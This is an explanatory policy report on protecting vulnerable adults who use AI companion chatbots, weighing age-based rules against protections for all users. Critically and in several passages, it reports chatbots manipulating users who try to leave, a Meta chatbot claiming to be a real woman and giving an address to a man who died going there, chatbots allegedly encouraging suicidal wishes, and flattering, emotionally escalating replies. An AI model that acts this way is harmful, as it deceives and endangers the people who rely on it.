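# Protecting vulnerable adult users of AI companion chatbots: risk, design and age-based rules

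## What companion chatbots are and which adults are called vulnerable

A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in a human-like way, can meet social needs and can keep up a relationship across conversations. People talk to it as a friend, partner or confidant. The software company Luka launched an early example, Replika, in 2017, reportedly as a "digital monument" to a dead friend of its co-founder Eugenia Kuyda (*Companion AI and Ethical Design*, 2026). *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites counts of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 by July 2025. Several US states have since passed laws on these products, often with special rules for children. But adult users and their families have also reported dependence, delusions, self-harm and suicide. People disagree over whether the law should protect these adults as well or leave them to choose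 for themselves.

### How a companion chatbot works

A companion chatbot's text comes from a large language model, which starts each exchange with no settled character and no record of earlier conversations. The operator (the company or person that makes the chatbot available to users) supplies both by sending the model written instructions and stored notes along with the user's message.

*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes Lita, a research companion that ran for about a month in the workplace messaging program Slack. Its persona instructions called for a casual character of roughly upper-primary-school age who answered in one or two sentences and avoided poetic phrases. A short-term store held the last 20 turns, and a long-term store held up to 100 facts about each user. A message that looks like a friend's passing thought can come from an automated process. In Lita, a separate loop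 checked every three minutes whether to write to the user unprompted. It picked one of three triggers (the conversation, a stored memory or a "thought" of the character's own), drafted a message, and passed the draft to a second language model call with instructions to block it in case of doubt.

Users see little of this machinery. On Replika they design an animated avatar and furnish its room, and the app shows a diary in the character's name. Rauh and colleagues think the diary and the memory features strengthen the illusion that the character goes on living while the app is closed. A character can also show that it remembers something without saying so. One user interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) described a role-play character who put the user's hand in his pocket, a familiar gesture between them, without mentioning that he had done it before.

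Companion chatbots also express emotion in their replies. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) set up Replika accounts in boyfriend or girlfriend mode, had simulated users talk to them, and classified the emotion in the replies. Curiosity made up 39.8% and caring 20.7%, while anger, annoyance, disgust, nervousness and remorse each made up less than 1%. Disapproval was also scarce, though a user who is talking about something dangerous may need some.

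People respond socially to companion chatbots even when they know they are talking to software. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, trace the habit back to ELIZA, an early chatbot whose users credited it with far more understanding than its simple mechanism justified. Fluent language normally comes from a person with beliefs and feelings, so readers infer a person behind it. Freire and colleagues argue that knowing the words come from a chatbot may not be enough to stop this inference. That is a problem for lawmakers, who have favoured requiring a notice that the chatbot is not human. Six of the seven key chatbot bills of 2025 required one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025).

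### Dedicated products and general-purpose chatbots

Some companies sell chatbots specifically as companions. Replika and Nomi each guide a new user through creating one character, and they build the product around the user's relationship with it. Character.AI users choose from a great many characters, often made by other users. Some people also use general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, for companionship.

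How far do the uses overlap? Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot. Participants ranked 16 roles that the chatbot might play for them. These are the average ranks for five of the roles, where 16 is the highest:

| Role | ChatGPT users | Replika users |
|---|---|---|
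| Assistant | 14.21 | 10.03 |
| Advisor | 12.90 | 10.59 |
| Therapist | 8.13 | 10.12 |
| Friend | 7.21 | 13.02 |
| Partner | 2.73 | 10.03 |

The two products differ clearly in romantic use but not in use for advice, and they differ less on therapy than their branding would suggest. The two groups of users also resembled each other on most measures of personality and mental health, although the Replika users reported more depression. Because the study recruited only heavy users, some of them from online fan communities, its results are weak evidence about the typical ChatGPT user. However, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that people sometimes unintentionally form relationships with chatbots they had been using for work. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* proposes the wider term "Intimate AI" for this reason, to cover intimacy with a system whether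 or not anyone designed it for that.

California's *SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and is able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The definition depends on what the system can do, not on how the company markets it or what most customers want from it. On a plain reading, a general-purpose chatbot with a memory and a friendly manner could meet every part.

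The definition has three exclusions. The first covers bots used only for customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical help. The second covers video-game characters that can't discuss mental health, self-harm, sex or anything else outside the game. The third covers stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship with the user nor tend to stir emotion. An assistant that someone uses both to draft reports and to talk about a divorce falls outside the first exclusion because it is not used only for productivity. The Future of Privacy Forum expects continuing uncertainty over general-purpose products, and says even a customer-service bot with returning customers might raise the question of what counts as a "sustained" relationship.

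New York's law, which came earlier in 2025, refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history and to send unsolicited prompts. These features are easier to check than a capacity to meet social needs. They also make the definition slightly narrower, so it is more likely to miss a product that people rely on but that has neither feature.

### How many adults use chatbots for company, and why

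Probably the best single estimate for the United States is that 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). It comes from a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Use for emotional support falls from 20% at ages 18 to 29 to 2% at 65 and over, and use for companionship falls from 7% to 1% (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

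Other surveys report much higher figures, mostly because they count a wider range of uses. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, classify 27% of internet-using US adults as AI companion users, but they include anyone who had used a chatbot for entertainment in the past six months, as 66% of the group had. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely, 32% had discussed their feelings with it and 9% had used it for romantic chat. These shares equal roughly 5%, 9% and 2% of all internet-using US adults, which is close to Pew's figures.

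Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the other findings. It reported that 35% of US adults had tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users, though many of them may have been counting ChatGPT as a companion app. In Britain, a survey of 2,028 adults in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that 33% had turned to AI at least once in the previous 12 months for company, social contact or emotional support, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

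The surveys agree that more people use general-purpose chatbots than dedicated companion apps. In the British data, 68% used general-purpose AI and 5% used a product designed for companionship. Among Rainie and Husser's companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI, but only 1% used Character.AI more than any other chatbot. A law that covered only dedicated apps would miss most of these adults, though it might still cover many of the most intense relationships.

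Reasons for using AI companions differ between groups of users. Bengio and colleagues reproduce the results of a survey of 404 regular users, in which enjoyment and curiosity were the top reasons, ahead of passing the time, reducing stress and seeking companionship. But the earlier studies that *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reviews found that romantic users' main motives were loneliness, isolation and dissatisfaction with human relationships.

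Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to a chatbot for comfort or advice. The most common reason for choosing AI over a person was not wanting to burden or worry someone (62.4%), followed by fear of judgment or misunderstanding (53.0%). Fewer (30.7%) said they couldn't afford professional help. Most (71.3%) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both, and only 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to. One in five feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant, who cared for a husband with Alzheimer's, worried that a hospital admission would leave him with nobody to watch him. Because the sample includes only people who had already chosen AI, it can't show how common these concerns and circumstances are among adults in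 distress. It does suggest that many people who turn to chatbots have someone else they could talk to.

### Three ways an adult can be vulnerable

In this report, a vulnerable adult is a person aged 18 or over whose condition or circumstances make harm from a chatbot more likely. This definition covers three different situations, and much of the argument about protection depends on which one people have in mind.

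Some adults are vulnerable for years because of a psychotic illness, cognitive decline or deep isolation. One respondent to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) wrote, "I live a very isolated life due to my health conditions", and relied on AI for social needs. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use, which would mean that the people at greatest risk use chatbots the most. The natural protection for these adults is tied to the person and stays in place, such as limits that the user sets while well or that a carer helps to set. This works only if the operator knows who needs it. Documents can prove a person's age, but a diagnosis is private, may be missing altogether, and is something many people would hesitate to type into a sign-up form. Some operators already ask about mental health. Rauh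 and colleagues found that Replika's lengthy survey for new users includes questions on it.

Some adults are vulnerable only during a temporary crisis. Someone with no diagnosis can have a week of suicidal thoughts after a bereavement, and someone with a diagnosis may be well for most of the year. In the study by Varadarajan and colleagues, 56.9% often or very often used AI to get through a moment of intense distress, and 52.0% used it that often as an outlet for ongoing concerns. The same person may do both. These moments are a tiny share of all use but still affect many people. The study cites an estimate by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Bengio and colleagues put the share with signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07%, or about 490,000 people.

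Protection in a crisis has to be based on what the user writes. It takes the form of a crisis protocol, a procedure for recognising signs of suicide or self-harm and directing the user to help. The operator does not need a diagnosis or a date of birth for this, but does have to analyse users' messages. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that this can mean keeping chat logs and drawing sensitive inferences about mental health. The system will also wrongly flag some users as being in crisis.

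A healthy adult may become vulnerable by growing dependent on a companion chatbot because of how it works. Rauh and colleagues examined the five companion apps with the most users that met their criteria, looking for "dark patterns", interface features that benefit the designer at the user's expense. They found substantial numbers in all five, including 87 cases of misleading, hidden or delayed information. One app, HiWaifu, prompts users to talk to similar characters when they close a chat. Another, Linky, includes slot-machine games.

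Attachment can also make users vulnerable when the company changes the product. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, and Manoli and colleagues recount that user complaints led to its temporary return. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 24% of companion users said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot". That doesn't show harm, since people would miss plenty of harmless pleasures as much. But if the design does create dependence, the users at risk can't be identified beforehand, and the remedy has to be changing the product for everyone.

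One person can be in all three situations at once. Among the participants in the study by Varadarajan and colleagues, 16.3% said AI was the only support they used, and 70% of that group reported suicidal thoughts in the past year. Nobody can tell from the survey whether the chatbot had replaced other support or whether these people had none to begin with. A restriction that helps in one case could take away a person's last source of support in the other.

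### Minor-only and all-user rules

The public argument began with children. The best-known early lawsuit concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died in 2024. Court documents alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had encouraged his suicidal wishes. ABA Journal's *Just like a bad suitor, AI personalities can be dangerous* reports that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle, and that Character.AI had begun removing open-ended chat for US minors in November 2025. Adult claimants filed suits over ChatGPT that same November. Lawmakers now have two kinds of rule to choose from, and a single statute can contain both. A minor-only rule applies only when the user is, or may be, under 18, such as the ban on AI companions for minors in the GUARD Act, a bill that senators introduced in October 2025. An all-user rule applies whatever the user's age, such as New York's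 requirement of reasonable efforts to detect and address self-harm. California requires a crisis protocol for everyone, but it requires a reminder to take a break every three hours only for users whom the operator knows to be minors, so a user can lose the reminder on turning 18.

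## The case for strict rules for minors and free choice for adults

The argument for drawing the line at 18 is that minors need protection from companion chatbots whether or not they want it, while adults should be free to use the same products even if some come to regret it. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, and the sponsors of a 2026 New York law make the case about minors. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, makes the case about adults but also opposes several restrictions on minors. The New York sponsors, in turn, do not argue for leaving adults free to choose. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who introduced the 2026 law, had earlier praised the state's all-user rules for protecting "vulnerable users", according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails*.

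### Why minors need special protection

The argument usually starts from the claim that adolescents judge risk less well than adults. In a statement included in the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, the National Alliance on Mental Illness supported the bill and called adolescents particularly vulnerable "given brain development and identity exploration".

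*Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, a Common Sense Media fact sheet for legislators, describes how the harm might occur. Emotional mirroring, validation and constant availability speed up attachment, which can then displace real relationships. A teenager who starts with homework questions and moves on to personal matters is more likely to take the replies as advice from a trusted friend. The fact sheet reports that nearly three-quarters of teens had used AI companions in 2025, and that one in three found the conversations as satisfying as those with real friends. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, concludes that "no one under 18 should use unsafe AI companion chatbots".

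The word "unsafe" matters because the New York law restricts features and does not ban chatbots for minors outright. The State Assembly passed it unanimously in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in October. Gioino (2026) quotes her in *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'* as saying there had been "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped".

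The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027, and prohibits 12 kinds of feature. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has emotions, claim a personal relationship with the user, offer personal opinions or flatter the user. It may not use health or personal information that the user disclosed in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. The law also prohibits sexually explicit output, promotion of self-harm, and encouragement to keep secrets or avoid professional help. It applies to general-purpose chatbots too, and each violation can cost an operator up to $25,000.

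Little on this list is specific to children. A chatbot that urges someone to hide their conversations from a doctor is also dangerous to a 30-year-old. Common Sense Media's own evidence includes seven lawsuits against OpenAI over alleged delusions and other harms, and most of the people involved were adults. So there is stronger evidence that chatbots can harm minors than that they harm minors more than adults.

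The authority that parents and the state have over minors may be a firmer basis for the age line than differences in vulnerability. They already make many decisions for a 15-year-old that they don't make for a 40-year-old. On this argument, lawmakers can restrict minors without showing that every 17-year-old is more vulnerable than every adult.

### Why adults should choose for themselves

FIRE's *The case for treating adults as adults* states the central premise: "Adulthood presumes the capacity for judgment, including the freedom to err." Because that capacity is presumed, adults may marry badly or spend every weekend on a video game without first proving their judgment. FIRE grants that adults are "neither impervious to nor helpless before AI's influence", but argues that unwise chatbot use by some adults doesn't justify state intervention. Evidence of such use therefore doesn't refute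 its argument.

FIRE also argues that conversation with a chatbot is speech. In *Same old playbook, new target*, it says the rights belong to people, not the software, because the user chooses words to ask a question or express a thought and the developer makes expressive choices when designing the chatbot. A legislature would then have no more power to punish a misleading or upsetting reply than a misleading or upsetting book. FIRE points out that courts have long refused to hold rappers and broadcasters liable for the psychological effects of their work on a willing audience.

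Thayer (2026) disputes this in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, arguing that chatbots work more like interactive services that respond to individual users than like a public square, and so have much weaker constitutional protection. The distinction also matters morally, because a companion chatbot produces its replies for one person, sometimes drawing on months of that person's confidences, whereas a song is the same for everyone who hears it. A private adviser would be a closer human comparison, and the law places duties on some advisers.

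The free speech argument applies to minors too. FIRE uses it against a Minnesota bill that would ban minors from "recreational" chatbots. Anyone who wants strict rules for minors and free choice for adults therefore needs another reason, such as authority or maturity, for treating the two groups differently.

Another premise is that companions comfort some isolated people. Researchers disagree about the effect of long-term use on loneliness, but the argument requires only that a restriction would hurt some adults who benefit, such as the people in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey who used no other support. John Coleman, a lawyer at FIRE, raises a related privacy concern in RealClearWire's *Senate’s Rush To Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (2026), asking whether someone trapped in an abusive relationship would still seek a chatbot's advice if they had to prove their identity first.

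The last premise is that rules written for the most vulnerable users make the service worse for everyone else. FIRE warns that if the lawsuits by adult ChatGPT users succeed, operators will have to treat everyone "as if they are on suicide watch". According to Coleman, the effect could spread beyond what a law forbids, because developers can't predict every reply. A company facing penalties of up to $100,000 per violation under the GUARD Act would block a lot of lawful conversation to be safe. Many adults would find a companion that met all 12 conditions on New York's list a poor one, because it could not bring up a bereavement they had described the day before.

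If 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI reports, a restriction on everyone would affect more than 600 others for each such user. That ratio isn't enough to decide whether the restriction is justified, because the share over a year is probably higher than in a single week, and losing a feature is a small harm next to a death. But it is a reason to give some weight to the quality of the service for ordinary users.

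FIRE would instead rely on existing law, which it says already covers fraud, defamation and discrimination, and would place liability on the person who commits the unlawful act, whatever tool they use. This approach works well when one person uses AI to cheat another, but it helps much less with companion chatbots, where the only person in the conversation may be the one who gets hurt.

### The dispute over age checks and bans

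A rule that treats adults and minors differently has to tell them apart, and people who broadly favour adult choice disagree sharply about how.

New York requires operators to use a permitted method of age assurance to determine that a user is not a minor before offering the listed features. A user's own statement counts as proof of being under 18 but not of being an adult. Adults who decline the check therefore get the same restricted version as minors. To protect privacy, operators must offer at least one method that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and they must generally delete the data immediately after the check. This partly answers Coleman's objection, though not for people who don't trust that their data will be protected.

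The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, would put the burden on parents. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) accepts that child suicides and other recent cases show a need for regulation, but rejects age checks for all users, restrictions on content and blanket bans for minors. She proposes instead a "child flag" that parents can switch on when they set up a device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content if it is on. Adults would not have to do anything or hand over any documents. She also favours parental controls and specific measures for children's conversations about suicide.

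In practice, the two approaches differ in their defaults. Under ITIF's plan, a child whose parents never set the flag gets the adult product, while in New York an adult who never completes an age check gets the child's product. ITIF's plan is clearly better for adult privacy, but it depends on attentive parents, and the children who most need protection may not have them.

The New York rules have also drawn criticism for vagueness. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Steyer called the law the strongest of its kind in the country, while Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, an encouraging word about a school essay might count as prohibited flattery.

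Common Sense Media joined OpenAI in backing a California ballot measure on protections for under-18s. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that some critics see the measure as a way to steer the state away from stricter requirements.

### Companies' "adult modes"

Some companies' policies set fewer limits for users they judge to be adults. ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Community Guidelines* quotes Character.AI as saying that its model for under-18s has "additional and more conservative classifiers" (automatic filters) than its adult model.

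OpenAI has come closest to adopting both parts of this view. Its published commitments for younger users include "Treat teens like teens", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised to "treat adult users like adults". In February 2025, according to Fortune (2025), the company relaxed its rules on sexual and violent content, describing the change as a move away from "AI paternalism". That October, Altman announced that verified adults would be able to generate erotica from December. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* that when critics objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the policy to age ratings for films.

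OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Engineers had trouble filtering out illegal sexual scenarios, and some investors thought the gain was too small for the risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the age-prediction system also mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. In early September 2026, the project still had no launch date and ChatGPT's existing limits on erotic content applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

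Better age checks would not have resolved every objection. OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan, warning that sexual conversations could foster unhealthy attachments with serious effects on mental health, a worry that applies to adults as much as to minors. So the company that had argued most publicly for adult choice held back partly because the product might harm adults, although commercial reasons may have mattered more.

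OpenAI has since gone further with rules for minors. In August 2026 it launched a teen version of ChatGPT, which is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) treats the launch as an admission that the company could make the adult version safer and chose not to. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media tested the teen version and found that its guardrails were not working as promised.

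*Toward Safer (and Sexier) Chatbots* reports that Elon Musk's company xAI took the opposite course to OpenAI and released sexually explicit chatbots in July 2025. By June 2026, sexual and other "not safe for work" uses made up "well over half" of traffic on its chatbot Grok, according to a report covered in Bell's *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (2026). Adults evidently want such products. In November 2026 two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies, as Scripps News reports in *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). Those suits concern sexualised images, so they are little evidence of whether sexual conversations with chatbots harm the adults who choose them.

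### Consent during psychosis or a suicidal crisis

The main objection to free choice for adults is that consent means little from someone who is psychotic or suicidal. FIRE's essay calls such cases tragic but doesn't discuss people who have temporarily lost the capacity it assumes adults have.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill made an older version of the argument from autonomy. He held that others should warn an adult about to take a risk, not stop them by force, but he made an exception for children and for anyone delirious or too agitated to reflect. On this view, freedom of choice doesn't extend to an acute crisis. Helping someone through a psychotic episode doesn't override their judgment, because the illness has already overridden it. But Mill's principle rules out treating other adults as if they were in the same condition.

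Altman similarly said OpenAI would respond differently to users in a mental-health crisis and give other adults a great deal of freedom. The company's October 2026 guidance covers the many cases in between. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. The model should instead raise consequences the user may have overlooked, help them reflect, and let them decide.

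This is probably the best reply available, but it depends on detecting the crisis. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of desired responses in conversations about suicide rose from 77% to 91% after an update in late 2025, but about one in eleven responses still fell short. Delusions may be harder to detect because a deluded person can sound calm and certain. Emotional reliance is even harder for this argument to address because it can grow over months, with no clear point at which the user's consent stops being valid.

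FIRE objects to a New York bill that would shut down certain companion bots for 24 hours after signs of possible self-harm. Someone who accepts Mill's exception could still share that objection, since a shutdown might remove the only support a person has that night. Limits that people choose for themselves while well would fit better with free choice for adults. Someone with bipolar disorder could ask in advance for late-night sessions to end, or for a friend to be alerted. But this protects only those who know they are at risk.

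### The factual claims behind the view

The case for strict rules below 18 and free choice above it rests partly on the moral claim that adults are entitled to make bad choices, which no study could refute. It also requires several things to be true in fact. Serious harm must be rare enough among adults, or concentrated enough in recognisable crises, that it remains reasonable to presume by default that adults have good judgment. Companions must give many adults something they value and couldn't easily get elsewhere. Operators must be able to tell adults from minors without driving away people who need privacy, and to recognise an adult who is losing the capacity to choose.

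The view also assumes that protecting everyone would take away something ordinary users would miss. FIRE and Coleman assert this without measuring it, and it is probably true of some protections but not others. Many adults would object if their companion lost its memory, but far fewer would object if it stopped encouraging them to keep secrets from their doctor. A rule for all users that made only changes of the second kind would take very little freedom from anyone.

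## The case for protecting users of every age

People who want rules to protect users of every age argue that the chatbot features blamed for harming children also harm adults. The Center for Humane Technology, a US group that campaigns for safer technology, made this case after seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025. The people at the centre of the suits were aged 17 to 48, and only one was a minor. The Center concluded that chatbots need "rigorous design changes", not just age checks, and that lawmakers should protect both children and adults.

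*Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), from the consumer group Public Citizen, lists those at risk as lonely people, older people and people who are psychologically vulnerable for other reasons, as well as the young. Claypool cites a Harvard case study reporting that Replika's internal research found heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as bipolar disorder, trauma, terminal illness or divorce. The company therefore knew who its heavy users were, though this doesn't show that Replika made anyone worse. Its executives considered turning the product into a mental health app but decided against it. Kuyda, the co-founder, spoke of the "health and PR risks of catering to people on the edge".

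*Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, in Issues in Science and Technology, adds older adults with dementia to the list. Claypool describes a 76-year-old man, weakened by a recent stroke, who set out to visit a Meta chatbot that had told him it was a real woman and given him an address. He fell on the way and died. An age check would not have protected him, but a rule against chatbots claiming to be human might have.

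Some psychiatrists have also called for central regulation. One of them, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, worked on a review of Danish psychiatric records that found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their illness, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

### Why an age line might miss the problem

The argument depends on the features working on adults too. Claypool cites a Harvard Business School study of 1,200 conversations on six companion apps. When users said goodbye, 37.4% of the replies used manipulation to keep them there, for example by implying that leaving was neglect. Users often did stay, partly out of politeness. A tactic that exploits politeness should work on both adults and teenagers, though perhaps not equally well.

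Advocates also doubt that anything relevant to the risk changes at 18. Claypool cites market data in which 65% of adult companion-app users were between 18 and 24. If adolescents need protection because their brains and identities are still developing, a student who has just left home probably needs some too. But this argument is only about risk, and it doesn't address the case for an age line based on the authority of parents and the state.

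Someone also has to notice when a user is in trouble, and the operator is often well placed to do so. Companion conversations can go on for months without anyone else reading them. OpenAI's figures, as Claypool reports them, suggest that about 1.2 million people a week show signs of emotional attachment to ChatGPT, a count no family or doctor could have made. Families do see things that operators can't, such as lost sleep or a lost job. One of the November lawsuits alleges that a man's wife saw him changing and pleaded with him to give up ChatGPT. He allegedly stopped for a time but then went back to it, and she had no power to change the product.

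A rule for everyone also has an advantage over New York's 2026 law because it needs no age check. Adults would not have to hand over documents, and a 15-year-old who lied about their age would still be protected.

In *From Bans to Recalls*, Bernstein (2026) argues that the law has to set a minimum safety standard for all companies, because a company that makes its companion safer on its own will lose users to competitors that put engagement first. The bans she discusses focus on children, but her point about competition applies to users of any age.

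### Three ways to protect adults

Advocates disagree about what operators should have to do, and an ordinary adult would notice some of their proposals much more than others.

One approach is to set a single safe default for everyone. Oduro (2026) makes recommendations of this kind in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, written for the research institute Data & Society. She would ban chatbots from simulating human presence, suggesting physical closeness or encouraging users to isolate themselves. She would also restrict designs that discourage people from leaving, and require chatbots to become less engaging over time. Someone who asks for recipes would notice little except more frequent reminders of the chatbot's limits, but someone with a romantic companion would lose a lot, because much of romantic role-play is pretending to be physically present.

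A default setting that adults can switch off restricts their freedom only slightly, but the people most attached to their companions might be the first to switch it off.

Another approach, which Oduro also recommends, leaves the ordinary product unchanged and adds protection when a user of any age shows signs of distress. The chatbot would then become less engaging, in ways clinicians helped design, and direct the user to a crisis line or another person. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, note that OpenAI already has systems to move users in severe distress to a less emotive model.

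Most adults would notice nothing on most days. But someone who wrote a dark short story might find their companion suddenly cold, and someone in real distress might feel rejected. Fraser and colleagues would have the chatbot adjust its tone and pace before it blocks anything, which should make both problems less severe.

A general duty of care would require operators to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, but would let them choose the steps. Fraser and colleagues favour an open-ended duty that would also require operators to act in users' best interests. They think vulnerability comes and goes with a person's situation and relationships, so they don't want the law to protect only fixed classes of people such as children. A similar 2025 North Carolina bill proposed a "duty of loyalty" to all users that would make platforms responsible for preventing emotional dependence, according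 to *AI companion chatbots are ramping up risks for kids*.

Adults might see no change when such a duty first took effect. Later changes would depend on what each operator thought a court would expect, and an operator worried about liability might restrict more than any legislature would have. Operators would also press for precise rules. According to Fraser and colleagues, the UK set out to impose a broad duty of care on online platforms but ended up with fairly specific rules, which protect a company from liability if it follows them.

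In the US Congress, the AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when one causes harm, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. In remarks published by the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), Senator Josh Hawley, a sponsor of the bill, said that parents "and any consumer" could use it. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which supports the bill, says it requires reasonable care without prescribing how companies make their products safe.

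### What the advocates have drafted

Some of the groups that argue from harm to adults have written their strongest rules for minors only. Claypool says further measures for vulnerable adults are "essential", but the model state law in his appendix bars human-like features only for minors and requires age verification to enforce the ban. Its duties to detect emergencies and to store as little data as possible do cover adults. The state attorney general could enforce these duties, but only minors and their parents or guardians could bring private lawsuits. Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions* (2025) reports that in late 2025 Public Citizen also joined a coalition that wanted to keep minors away from humanlike companions altogether. Claypool calls protecting children "the obvious first step", and Public Citizen does support the AI LEAD Act, so the group may be starting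 where it expects to win.

Another model law has become narrower over time. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) wrote *People-First Chatbot Bill* on behalf of two consumer and privacy groups and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. They say the bill "intentionally protects all users". The January version would have required operators to assess their chatbots every month for risks to users of any age, and to reduce those risks as the state's rules required. The June version is more specific about the risks, which include suicide attempts, psychiatric emergencies, emotional dependence and compulsive use. But it requires operators to disable dangerous features only for users who they know, or should know, are under 18. For adults, operators need only assess the risks and publish the results.

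Under both versions of the bill, adults would still have a strong claim to compensation, because an operator is liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the operator took all reasonable care. This is stricter than a duty of care, and it might push companies to change the adult product anyway. It would also give them the strongest reason to treat every adult as fragile, which FIRE fears. Legislators in several states have already introduced the bill, according to EPIC, a privacy group that is one of its sponsors.

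Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, argues for a duty of care almost entirely on behalf of children. The group's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) asks Congress to make companies prevent "reasonably foreseeable harms to minors" and publish the results of child-safety tests. It argues that features such as memory and personification exploit young users' developmental vulnerabilities, which is a reason to treat minors differently. But in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, Nonnecke (2026) makes the group's case partly by comparison with car safety and consumer product laws. Those laws also protect adults, so her precedents support a wider duty than the one she asks for.

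A duty towards minors would indirectly help adults if operators couldn't tell the two apart, because they would then have to make one product safe for both. But a company that can sort its users by age could comply by building a separate product for teenagers, as OpenAI has done, and leave the adult version unchanged.

### The charge of paternalism

The obvious objection to rules that cover all users is that they stop competent adults from having a product they want. Claypool replies that when Altman promises to treat adult users like adults, he really means to treat them "like guinea pigs". Adults can consent to a risk they understand, but Claypool says the risks of AI companions are still very poorly understood.

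Many people also never chose to have an AI companion. The Center for Humane Technology points out that the people in the November lawsuits began by asking ChatGPT about topics such as coding, sports and recipes. The Center says that OpenAI then released GPT-4o in May 2024, without warning, and that the chatbot became more emotional and flattering. If that account is right, these users didn't knowingly accept the risks of an intimate relationship with a machine. This argument is much weaker for someone who downloads Replika to have a girlfriend.

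Another reply is that safety rules restrict the company without restricting the user. Winters and colleagues compare a harmful chatbot to a faulty airbag. The comparison works for manipulative goodbyes, which hardly anyone wants, but not for affection, which many users want and pay for. Claypool reports that when Replika disabled intimate conversation after Italian authorities began investigating alleged harms to children, users grieved as if they had lost a partner, and some posted suicide-hotline details on the app's Reddit forum. An abrupt change meant to protect children had hurt adults. Claypool's model law recommends winding down children's access slowly for this reason, and adults would need the same care.

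Fraser and colleagues avoid one insulting form of paternalism, treating everyone with a chatbot companion as ill. They write that emotional attachment to a chatbot is not inherently unhealthy, that users usually know they are talking to software, and that companions often add to human relationships without replacing them. They argue that operators owe users a duty of care because users' reliance gives operators power over them. But if operators must act in users' best interests, someone has to decide what those interests are, and the user may disagree.

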